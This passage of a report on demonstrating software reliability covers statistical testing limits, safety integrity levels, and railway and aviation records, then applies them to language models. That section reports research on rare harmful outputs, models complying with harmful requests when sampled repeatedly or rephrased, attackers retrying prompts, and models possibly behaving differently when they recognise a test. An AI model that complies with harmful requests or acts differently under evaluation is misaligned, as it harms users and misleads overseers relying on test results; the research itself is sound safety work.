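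Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives few inputs in service and a simulator can run each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could be shown to meet the same flight target in 1.32 years. They did not expect this to help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second in normal service, so simulation would save little time. Someone also has to check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

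### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Littlewood and Strigini looked at the same problem from the position of an assessor who has to decide what to believe. Suppose that the assessor has no prior opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a one in 1,000 chance of running another million. To reach even odds of it surviving a billion hours, the assessor would have to watch it for a billion hours. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours can reach even odds of a million only by nearly believing in those odds before testing begins.

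That belief would have to come from other evidence, so Littlewood and Strigini examined each of the usual candidates:

- A development method may have a good record. If ten out of ten earlier products succeeded, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12. That leaves a one in 12 chance of missing the target, even on the generous assumptions that the new project is like the old ones and that somebody has verified their success.
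- Separate teams can write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Experiments had shown some improvement, but much less than independent failures would give, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.
- A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. It cannot show that the specification suits the real tank. If the specification itself gave the pressure limit in the wrong unit, a program with the same mistake would pass.

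In their analysis, combining these sources raises confidence only a little, and the reliability that can be shown still falls several orders of magnitude short of what the most demanding systems need. (Researchers have since developed more formal ways to include process evidence in such a calculation.) They advised designing plants and vehicles that do not need such extreme reliability from software. They mention British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

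Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as showing that 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ is the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate for any software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit and that a single limit for all systems would be absurd. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. By 2011, cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but longer tests also rely more on the simulator and on whatever decides whether each result was right.

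### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of 3/p is simple because it leaves a great deal to its assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, wrote about them because developers were taking numbers from Annex D without checking that the conditions held. The main ones are these:

- The demands in the test follow the operational profile of the intended use.
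- A trustworthy judge, human or automatic, recognises every failure.
- The version that passes the test is the version that goes into service. If a failure leads to a fix, the count starts again.
- The odds of failure stay the same from one demand to the next, whatever happened before.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile must be identical, and they give an example of why a similar one is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier leaves the mode out of its records because it isn't part of normal use. If a new plant occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, however many hours without failure the supplier has recorded.

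It can also be hard to know what the inputs are. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A harder case is an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs, which a company wants to use for a SIL 3 function. An operating system accumulates data in memory from the moment it starts, so its behaviour can depend on what happened hours earlier. To get independent trials, the assessor has to treat each whole session, from start-up to shutdown, as one demand. But hardly any two sessions have exactly the same sequence of inputs, so nobody can show that future sessions will match the recorded ones. Ladkin considers the exercise close to infeasible, although Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating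 systems.

### Counters and leap days

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject this kind of model for most software. They mainly dispute its assumption that the odds of failure stay constant. A program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero, will succeed 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that cannot handle 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, will run without failure for about 35,000 hours and then fail on the leap day in 2020. In both cases, they argue, a long record without failures would create high confidence just before a failure.

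Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these tests are badly designed. An engineer who wants independent trials has to define what counts as a trial and reset the program's memory before each one. The counter would then always start from zero, in testing and in service. In the leap-day example, the date is an input to the program, and running the program on past dates, however many, does not support a conclusion about a future date that it treats differently. Littlewood and Strigini call this case a textbook sampling mistake, since a proper test would include all the kinds of date on which the program will run.

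The zero-failure rule also supports weaker claims than Daniels and Tudor suggest. At 95% confidence, 35,000 failure-free hours support a claim of no more than one failure in about 11,700 hours, which is too weak even for SIL 1. The leap-day program fails about once in 35,000 hours, so the claim would be true. Similarly, 65,535 failure-free runs support a claim of no more than one failure in about 22,000 runs, and the program with the counter fails less often than that. But these averages don't show the danger of simultaneous failures. If 1,000 plants use the leap-day program, all of them will lose their protection on the same day.

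Both sides think that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing, and Ladkin accepts that engineers cannot simply look up a number in Annex D. They disagree mainly about what to do when testing cannot provide enough statistical evidence. Daniels and Tudor rely on formal methods, better requirements and the record of airliners built to the DO-178B standard and its successor. They point out that no catastrophic loss of one of these aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that 30 years of good experience is itself a statistical argument, and that somebody should work out how strong it is. The critics of Daniels and Tudor have the better case on the narrower question of whether the model can ever apply to software, because it worked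 for Sizewell B.

### What a million prompts can show

A language model seems much easier to test than a flight computer. Its developer can run many copies at once, start each conversation from the same state, and send millions of prompts without human help. If three million realistic prompts produce no failures, and the judge reliably detects failures, the failure rate is below one in a million at 95% confidence. Tests of this size can easily measure how often a model makes arithmetic mistakes or refuses harmless requests.

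How low the rate of severe failures must be depends on how often people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily. To support a claim of less than one failure a year at that volume, a developer would need to test more than a trillion prompts without a failure.

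Testing a model on a single answer to each question reveals very little about such rates. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. None of the requests used a jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to get around a model's training.

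### Estimating failures too rare to count

Several groups have tried to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for them to occur naturally. In the most common method, importance sampling, researchers alter the inputs or the model so that the failure becomes frequent, count the failures, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure.

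Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in a controlled setting. They drew random strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) from exactly defined distributions and asked how often small language models would output a particular token next. The true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, too few to expect the token to appear even once with ordinary sampling. To check the estimates, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion samples.

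They compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to activity that would produce the rare token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the failure. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, which could mean that the failure is extremely rare or that the search was poor.

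Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this happened frequently for the rarest tokens in the same benchmark. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a billion. The method simulates internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats. Its estimates were less biased overall but scattered more widely from one token to another.

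Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu's method generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in an audit of catastrophic risks, the method that overestimated could score better. Even the reference rates used to check the estimates are uncertain for events this rare, since an event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

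The models in both studies had one to four layers, far fewer than commercial models, and the "failure" was a single token following random text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify safety.

Angell and colleagues worked with complete answers from more realistic models. They altered each model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which the zero-failure rule would need 30,000 samples without a failure. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per question, which is too few to check the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces.

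Their most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4, one of the models in the study, had an estimated one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst rephrasing, the chance was 19%. A rate measured for one question is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one.

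To estimate the risk of a whole deployment from individual requests, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict floods higher than any on record. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) used it to forecast the highest risk among future requests from the risks in a smaller test set. Because sampling was impractical, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful reply as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful reply. Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their own estimates. From 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests, they could predict well how likely the remaining 70% were to include a request above a given level of risk. But they had split one collection at random, so the experiment shows that forecasts can extend to more requests of the same kind, not whether they hold for different kinds.

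The method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's weights, which outside assessors often lack. Their experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting methods from statistical physics to find and measure many kinds of rare outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. None of this work yet gives a rate at which a commercial AI agent causes serious harm.

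### What blocks a rate for severe failures

Better statistics would not be enough, because every assumption behind the calculation is doubtful for AI models. Nobody knows the operational profile before release. Users will bring tasks that the developer did not foresee, and test scores may not predict how well the model handles them. This mismatch matters most for rare failures, because their rate can depend on a small group of unusual inputs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

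Attackers are a separate problem because they choose their inputs. Someone who knows the right prompt can deliberately trigger a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion prompts. An attacker can also keep trying. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time, sending it 10,000 times gives about a 63% chance of getting at least one. An attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's skill, motive and number of attempts, and a sample of normal traffic contains little information about any of them.

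Somebody then has to judge the results. For short answers, developers can use another model as the judge, but its errors soon matter more than the failures it is meant to detect. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, three million answers will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If it also misses half of the harmful answers, a clean result supports a claim only half as strong. Long tasks are harder to judge. To show that an AI agent causes serious damage on fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need 30,000 clean tasks. If an expert needs an hour to check each one, checking them all will take more than 16 years of full-time work.

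The developer would probably have replaced the model several times before that work was finished. Strictly, the work has to start again for each new version, unless someone can show that the change did not affect the failures in question. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix to conventional software can do, so confidence in the fixed program has to be rebuilt through long failure-free use.

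A popular model can receive three billion real prompts within days of its release. That is more than most developers could ever test, and the prompts have exactly the right operational profile. But by then the public is already exposed to the model's failures, and nobody checks most of its answers.

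## Does software built by a stricter process fail less often?

Nobody can measure very low failure rates before software is used, so IEC 61508 calls for stricter methods as the SIL rises. This makes sense only if stricter methods produce software that fails less often. If the levels worked as the table of bands implies, SC 3 software would fail dangerously about a tenth as often as SC 2 software, and SC 4 software about a tenth as often as SC 3 software.

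Someone could test this by following many programs built to each level and counting their dangerous failures in service, but the data are scarce. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* that software failures are hard to detect in accidents, that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and that the target rates are extremely low. Jackson (2009) writes in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that American road-safety authorities keep records of about 40,000 fatal accidents a year, which researchers can use to link design features to risk, but that no government agency at the time recorded the fatal accidents in which software played a part.

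### Where the technique tables came from

By the early 1980s, engineers had devised many techniques for preventing or finding software errors. The experts who drafted what became IEC 61508 sorted these techniques into four groups by how well they expected each to work, according to *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019). Short, a retired railway engineer, concludes that they must have relied on engineering judgement, since they had little or no data. He compares the standard's approach to welding, where a builder can't test every weld and so relies on the welding process and the welder's competence.

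An engineer can cut up a sample of welds to find out how often a given process produces a bad one. Software has no equivalent test, because programs differ from each other much more than welds do, and the faults that matter most may not show up for years.

Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, says that the processes assigned to each SIL come from "value judgements" about what a reasonable claim requires. He passes on a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, that following the SIL 3 process for a customer who needs a SIL 3 system doesn't prove that the developer has built one. Following the process does produce the kind of evidence that good practice expects at SIL 3, and an assessor can confirm that. Redmill thinks such evidence increases confidence but is usually too weak to show that the system meets its target.

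Habli and colleagues see a gap between process evidence and a required failure rate. They quote a 2001 paper in which John McDermid, a software safety researcher, reviewed the evidence and found that it did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid added that his assessment was not conclusive. He had found a lack of support for the assumption, not evidence against it.

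Jackson reached a similar view eight years later, but he accepts that a company can sometimes predict the defect rate of its next product from its own records of similar products. Process quality may therefore predict results within one firm that keeps making the same kind of product. But IEC 61508 needs this link to hold for any competent firm and any kind of program.

### Counting faults instead of failures

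Faults are easier to study than failures because testers find them in large numbers. Turning a number of faults into a failure rate takes some theory. Suppose that a fault causes r failures per hour, and that testers run the program for T hours and fix the fault if it shows itself. The fault escapes with probability e^(−rT), so on average it adds r × e^(−rT) to the failure rate in service. If r is large, testing almost certainly finds the fault. If r is small, the fault seldom causes trouble. The worst case lies in between, at r = 1/T, where the fault adds 1/(eT). For N faults, the limit is therefore

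failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

where e is about 2.718. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, applied this formula to a real safety-related system whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in these discoveries, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

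Bishop mentions empirical arguments that the true failure rate is at most ten times lower than the formula's limit. Even then, the system would go no more than 28,800 hours on average between dangerous failures. It later ran for 3,000 hours without one, which fits the prediction but is far too short to show whether it reached SIL 1. The system was still acceptable for its purpose, because other protection limited the harm from a dangerous failure. This is a single anonymous project, though Bishop describes its data as fairly typical of SIL 1 work.

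The calculation also shows why a set of techniques can't correspond to one failure rate. The technique tables do not vary with the size of the program, but the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the amount of code. Bishop estimates that the same process, applied to a program of 10,000 lines, would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, or one in every 20 such programs. With 10,000 hours of testing, the worst case for the small program would be one dangerous failure in about 540,000 hours, which meets SIL 1. For the large program it would be one in 14,000 to 27,000 hours, which does not meet SIL 1.

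Bishop reckons that each step up the scale requires a tenfold reduction in the density of dangerous faults, so going from SIL 1 to SIL 4 requires a 1,000-fold reduction. Reported fault densities vary much less than that. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) says he and three other specialists agreed that good practice produces software with fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines. The best results he knew of came from Praxis, a British company that specialised in mathematically checked software. It reported 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines for a system that helps helicopters land on ships, and 0.04 for a smart-card project.

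One defect and 0.04 differ by a factor of 25. If dangerous failures fell in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, the best methods would improve on ordinary good practice by a little more than one SIL. That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the range the standard covers. The figures also come from different projects, whose defects may not have been equally easy to find.

Ladkin distinguishes strict management from mathematical methods, though both are often called "process". He says nobody has reliably shown that following a model of good management, such as the Capability Maturity Model, correlates with software quality. He has more confidence in mathematical methods, which can eliminate whole classes of error. For example, a tool's proof that a program never divides by zero gives much more direct information about the program than a record that the right people attended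 a review.

Controlled comparisons of methods are rare, and their results can be mixed. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 experiment in which the organisers planted 48 errors in six pieces of automotive software. One person reviewed the designs by hand, another used a commercial checking tool, and a third used a tool based on formal methods. All three found all 48 errors. The formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and it took 60 to 80% less time. Tudor's company makes that tool. The experiment is better evidence that formal methods save time than that they leave fewer faults behind, since the manual review also found every planted error.

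### Two levels of aircraft software

One study seemed to compare two levels of process directly. In the mid-1990s, Lockheed was developing the C-130J, a military transport aircraft whose software had to meet the DO-178B standard. Level A, the strictest level, covers software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. The British Ministry of Defence, the first customer, also wanted independent analysts to examine the Level A and Level B code without running it.

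German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, published results from this kind of work on military aircraft software. Level A requires an expensive form of testing that Level B does not. In this testing, each separate condition in a decision must be shown to affect the outcome. Yet German reported no significant difference between the two levels in the rate of anomalies, the analysts' word for anything they found wrong. He gave no separate figures for the levels. He did give figures for programming languages, and the differences were large:

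| Language | Average anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 | 50 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| SPARK | 4 | – | – |

About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, cited an earlier publication of these results as evidence that stricter practices had not affected defect rates. He argued that engineers should abandon SILs because SILs set targets that nobody can verify, and so encourage developers to satisfy the standard instead of making the product safe.

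Dewi Daniels, of Daniels and Tudor, led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J code, and he disputes the comparison. In a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, he explained that the schedule was tight, so many suppliers handed over their code before it had gone through the verification that DO-178B requires (Daniels, 2014, *OpenSSL Bug*). He later wrote that this was true of most of the software (Daniels, 2019, *Thorough Test Suite?*). If most of the Level A code had not yet had its extra testing, the study can't show whether that testing works.

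The anomaly rates are also much higher than true defect rates would be, because the analysts' seven or so categories covered everything from faults that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels analysed the worst C program, the one with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. He found that the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. He later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had hired a single contractor to write the code. The program failed its certification review, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

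Daniels defends DO-178B, and he was recalling events from around 20 years earlier. When another engineer who had worked on the aircraft asked whether he meant all of the code, Daniels said that some of it might have been fully verified. But he was there, and German's article does not say what stage the code had reached. Thomas accepted that the article was misleading if the data were as poor as Daniels said, and wrote that it "certainly misled me". Nobody should now cite the study as evidence of whether Level A software is better than Level B software.

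The differences between languages are real but hard to interpret. Only one program was written in SPARK, and its developers had also written a formal specification and proved properties of the code. Its low anomaly rate may reflect the language, the whole approach or the people. Daniels remembers larger differences between vendors than between languages, and the best C programs had fewer anomalies than the worst Ada programs.

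The worst C program offers some support for the weaker view of process evidence, that poor work should limit a claim. An inexperienced supplier and a cursory review produced very bad code, and an assessor who knew only about the supplier and the review would have been right to refuse it a high rating. One case can't show how reliable such warnings are.

Part of Thomas's argument is also unaffected by the correction. He objects to reserving the strongest methods for the highest SILs, because several projects found that methods that reduce defects also save money. If that is generally true, developers of SIL 1 software have as much reason to use these methods as developers of SIL 4 software.

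### 81,000 years of railway signalling

Railways have used electronic signalling for decades, and much of it is supposed to meet SIL 4, which requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Short estimated whether this equipment meets that limit, counting hardware and software failures together. His estimate covers computers on trains that use the European train control system, and four makes of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting train movements.

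| Equipment | Numbers that Short found or estimated | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|
| European train control, on trains | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 300 million |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007, first installed in 1985 | 150 million |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014, over an assumed 20 years | 150 million |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400 by 2014, estimated from the number of signals | 60 million |
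| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016, first used in 1989 | 50 million |
| Total | | 710 million |

The total is about 81,000 years of operation. Most of the numbers came from manufacturers' publicity. For the interlockings, Short assumed that the number of installations grew steadily until the date of his source and then stopped growing. He cut the total for the trains to a third, because trains don't run all day and some of the units counted were only under contract.

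He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling, and railway accidents attract so much attention that he was confident none had happened. To avoid concluding that the accident rate was zero, he calculated as if there had been one:

1 ÷ 710 million hours ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour

However, the standard's limit applies to unsafe failures, most of which do not cause accidents. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Companies rarely publish such failures, and one may go unnoticed if the signal soon corrects itself. The European railway agency reported just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year between 2011 and 2015, but did not count those in electronic equipment separately.

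Short therefore estimated the number from a different kind of event. Between 1992 and 2001, British trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted. That is about 500 such events for each accident. If unsafe signalling failures lead to accidents about as rarely, one accident would imply about 500 failures. Allowing for a ratio of anywhere from 100 to 1,000, and rounding the accident rate down to 10⁻⁹, Short arrived at

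10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour

This is the SIL 2 band. SIL 4 requires a rate at least ten times lower than the bottom of that range.

The result is an upper limit calculated as if one accident had happened, although none had. The limit is high mainly because Short could count so few hours, so it doesn't show that SIL 4 signalling performs only as well as SIL 2. If the true accident rate were one in 710 million hours, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no accidents in that time, so his limit holds with only about 63% confidence. A limit with 95% confidence would be three times higher. The range for unsafe failures would then be roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁶, which extends into SIL 1.

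The ratio of 500 to one could also be wrong. A driver who passes a red signal may realise the mistake and brake, while a driver who sees a false green has no reason to. If unsafe signalling failures cause accidents more often for this reason, there must have been fewer of them than Short estimated, and the equipment is better. He had first-hand accounts of only three unsafe failures, one of which occurred in testing before the equipment entered service. If the other two were the only failures in 710 million hours, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within SIL 4, but we can't tell from this evidence whether there were two failures or 500.

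Short left out a lot of equipment because he had no figures for it, including most makes of interlocking, the axle counters that detect trains, and the systems used on metros. He then added some of it by guesswork, doubling the hours for interlockings and assuming 25 remote control units and 25 axle-counter computers for each interlocking. Together with the trains, this gives about 42 billion hours, so 500 failures would be a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Short rounded this to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. About 98% of the hours are assumed, and he called the result a conjecture.

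Someone might object that 1,000 copies of one program are evidence about only one program. Short replies that the program runs in 1,000 different situations. This is a good answer for faults that depend on local conditions, such as an unusual track layout, but a weaker one for a fault like the leap-day error, which would affect every copy on the same day.

The study has no comparison group, so even complete data on SIL 4 equipment couldn't show whether equipment built to SIL 2 would have done worse. The railway software standard, EN 50128, prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so its software process could not explain a tenfold difference between them. Some of the interlockings are also older than the European standards. Short includes them because the standards mostly codified what good signalling engineers already did. The equipment's record may therefore reflect those engineers'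 habits more than the standards themselves.

### Thirty years of airliners

Civil aviation has the strongest favourable record, and Daniels and Tudor rely on it where testing falls short. In the nearly 30 years to 2022, nobody attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to meet its requirements. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2022.

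Suppose, for illustration, that an average of 15,000 jets with such software had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 30 years without a loss of this kind. That would be 1.35 billion flight hours. By the rule of three, this record would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that all the software on an aircraft taken together causes less than one such loss in 450 million flight hours, a rate few complex technologies could match.

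But the software process is only one of the things that can prevent the loss of an aircraft. Airliners also have backup systems, and pilots can often recover when equipment malfunctions. If a program fails and the pilots land safely, the failure does not appear in a count of lost aircraft. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to a small number of accidents and in-flight upsets.

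Regulators do not rely on process alone either. At a meeting that one of the two authors attended, the European aviation regulator said it would not accept good development practice as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. Daniels and Tudor think this position has a weak basis, partly because the regulator never formally issued the draft document behind it. Even so, the position means that the whole record cannot be attributed to the process.

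The kind of software probably helps too. The military aircraft programs in German's article included anti-skid brakes and radio altimeters, and some had only 3,000 lines. Programs like these do a narrow job and, on Bishop's reasoning, should contain few faults. Aircraft software also tends to change slowly, so a proven version can fly for years and build up a record that a product changing every few weeks never could. The development standard changed little too when DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, with only minimal changes to the core text.

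The count's most important omission is accidents in which the software met its requirements. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers had deployed late because the software required both main landing gear legs to register the aircraft's weight first. In 2007, another A320 overran the runway in São Paulo after the pilot had pulled only one thrust lever into reverse. The software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before it would deploy either reverser. The count excludes both of these accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes for the same reason.

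It is fair to exclude requirements errors in one respect, because DO-178B is mainly meant to ensure that software carries out its requirements, and it appears to do this very well, judging by the record. Daniels and Tudor openly call requirements the weak link. But IEC 61508 counts a wrong specification as a cause of systematic failure, and it makes no difference to passengers whether the mistake was in the requirements or the code. As a measure of how often a system will do something dangerous, the figure omits what may be the largest category of failures.

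Data on software failures, as opposed to crashes, are harder to find. Short, and Habli and colleagues, both cite a 1996 study by Martin Shooman, who analysed American aviation databases and found signs of fewer than one failure in ten million hours for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. That figure is impressive and comes from use rather than a forecast, but it is still 100 times aviation's target of one in a billion hours.

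The aviation record supports the claim that a demanding process can be part of a very safe system when combined with backups, trained operators and years of experience with similar products. It doesn't show that Level A software fails less often than Level B. Like the railway study, it also has no control group, because there is no comparable fleet of airliners with carelessly built software.

### What a developer may claim

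In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that people who depend on IEC 61508 still did not agree on what using SIL-grade practices shows. Two engineers could sign the same certificate giving the tank's controller an SC 3 rating, even if one takes the rating to mean that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean only that an assessor found the recommended work done properly.

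The evidence can support only the second reading. Most of the practices aim to prevent or find faults, so Littlewood and Strigini see them as evidence about the probability that software contains no relevant fault (the "probability of perfection"), not about a particular failure rate. They also think it reasonable to demand stricter practices for more critical software. An assessor does not need to know exactly how many failures a review prevents to refuse a high rating to a supplier who skipped the reviews. But the assessor would need that number to accept a rating in place of a failure rate, and neither the railway study nor the aviation record provides it.

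Anyone adapting the scale for AI developers can keep the idea of withholding permission after poor work. They can't assume a tenfold drop in failure rate from one level to the next, because nobody has shown that stricter processes produce that drop even in conventional software.

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Railway companies and their suppliers already keep records of unsafe failures, and Short published his incomplete estimate partly to persuade them to share their data. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a simpler count of how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false. Nobody was keeping that count in 2011.

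## What can process evidence prove about the probability of failure?

DO-178C requires aircraft software to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. The extra work should make a certifier more confident of something, but it isn't obvious what. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider two answers. Perhaps each step up should persuade the certifier that the software has fewer faults, and so a lower failure rate. Or perhaps every level concerns the same property, such as having no dangerous faults at all, and the extra work only makes the certifier more certain that the software has it. They base their theory on the second answer.

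In Littlewood and Strigini's view, good practice is evidence that a system has no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Engineers review the specification of the tank's trip to remove every mistake, not to leave just enough for one failure in 5,000 demands. If they succeed, the failure rate from design faults is zero. If they miss one fault, the rate depends on how often the plant triggers it, which could be once in 500 demands or once in 50 million.

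### A chance of being perfect

The probability of perfection, P, is an assessor's degree of belief that a system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) prefer "perfect" to "correct" because engineers judge correctness against a detailed specification. A trip that follows a specification with the wrong pressure limit is correct but not perfect, while one with a spelling mistake on its display can still be perfect if it always closes the valve when required.

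P describes the assessor's uncertainty about the program. The program already either contains a dangerous fault or doesn't, and P = 0.9 means that the assessor is 90% sure it doesn't. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic. People have the same kind of uncertainty about a possibly bent coin's chance of landing heads, and more tosses will reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, which decides the next toss of a fair coin, however well people know the coin, and which pressure readings the trip will receive next year.

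A perfect program never fails, so the chance of surviving any number of demands is at least P, the probability that the program is perfect. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90% sure that its software will cause no accident, an assessor would have to know that the software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. A P of 0.9 gives at least the same assurance. P also does not depend on the operational profile, so the claim still holds when the product moves to a new plant, provided the range of possible demands and the required responses stay the same.

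The weakness is the remaining 10% chance that the program has a fault. P gives no information about how often a faulty program fails, and it might fail on every demand. Strigini and Povyakalo expect that regulators and the public would also want some limit on how often it fails, which operating experience can provide.

### What a clean record adds

Suppose that the program has handled n demands without failure, and that the assessor wants to know its chance of surviving n more. With probability P it is perfect. Otherwise it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. A faulty program survives n demands with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Call this x. It survives 2n demands with probability x². The chance of surviving the next n demands, given that it survived the first n, is the chance of surviving all 2n divided by the chance of surviving the first n:

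(P + (1 − P)x²) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor doesn't know q, and so doesn't know x, but can look for the value between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. If x is close to 0, a faulty program would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record is strong evidence of perfection. If x is close to 1, the fault is so rare that the next n demands will probably pass too. The worst case lies in between, at x = √P ÷ (1 + √P), where the fraction equals

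2√P ÷ (1 + √P)

Spreading the assessor's belief over many values of q can't lower the result, because the average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x.

| Probability of perfection, P | Chance of surviving as many demands again |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | at least 0.997 |
| 0.9 | at least 0.974 |
| 0.5 | at least 0.828 |
| 0.1 | at least 0.481 |
| 0.01 | at least 0.182 |
| 0 | no guarantee |

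The formula does not depend on the number of demands. A program with a P of 0.9 that has run without failure has at least a 97.4% chance of handling the same number of demands again without failure, whether that number is 100 or a million.

A million successes count for nothing in the last row because, with P = 0, the worst case includes an assessor who was certain from the start that the program was bad and would attribute any clean record to luck. Even a modest P excludes that assessor. For example, if the trip has passed 3,000 realistic simulated demands, will face 30 real ones in its life, and P is only 0.5, a version of the same calculation with a shorter future gives it at least a 99.7% chance of getting through all 30.

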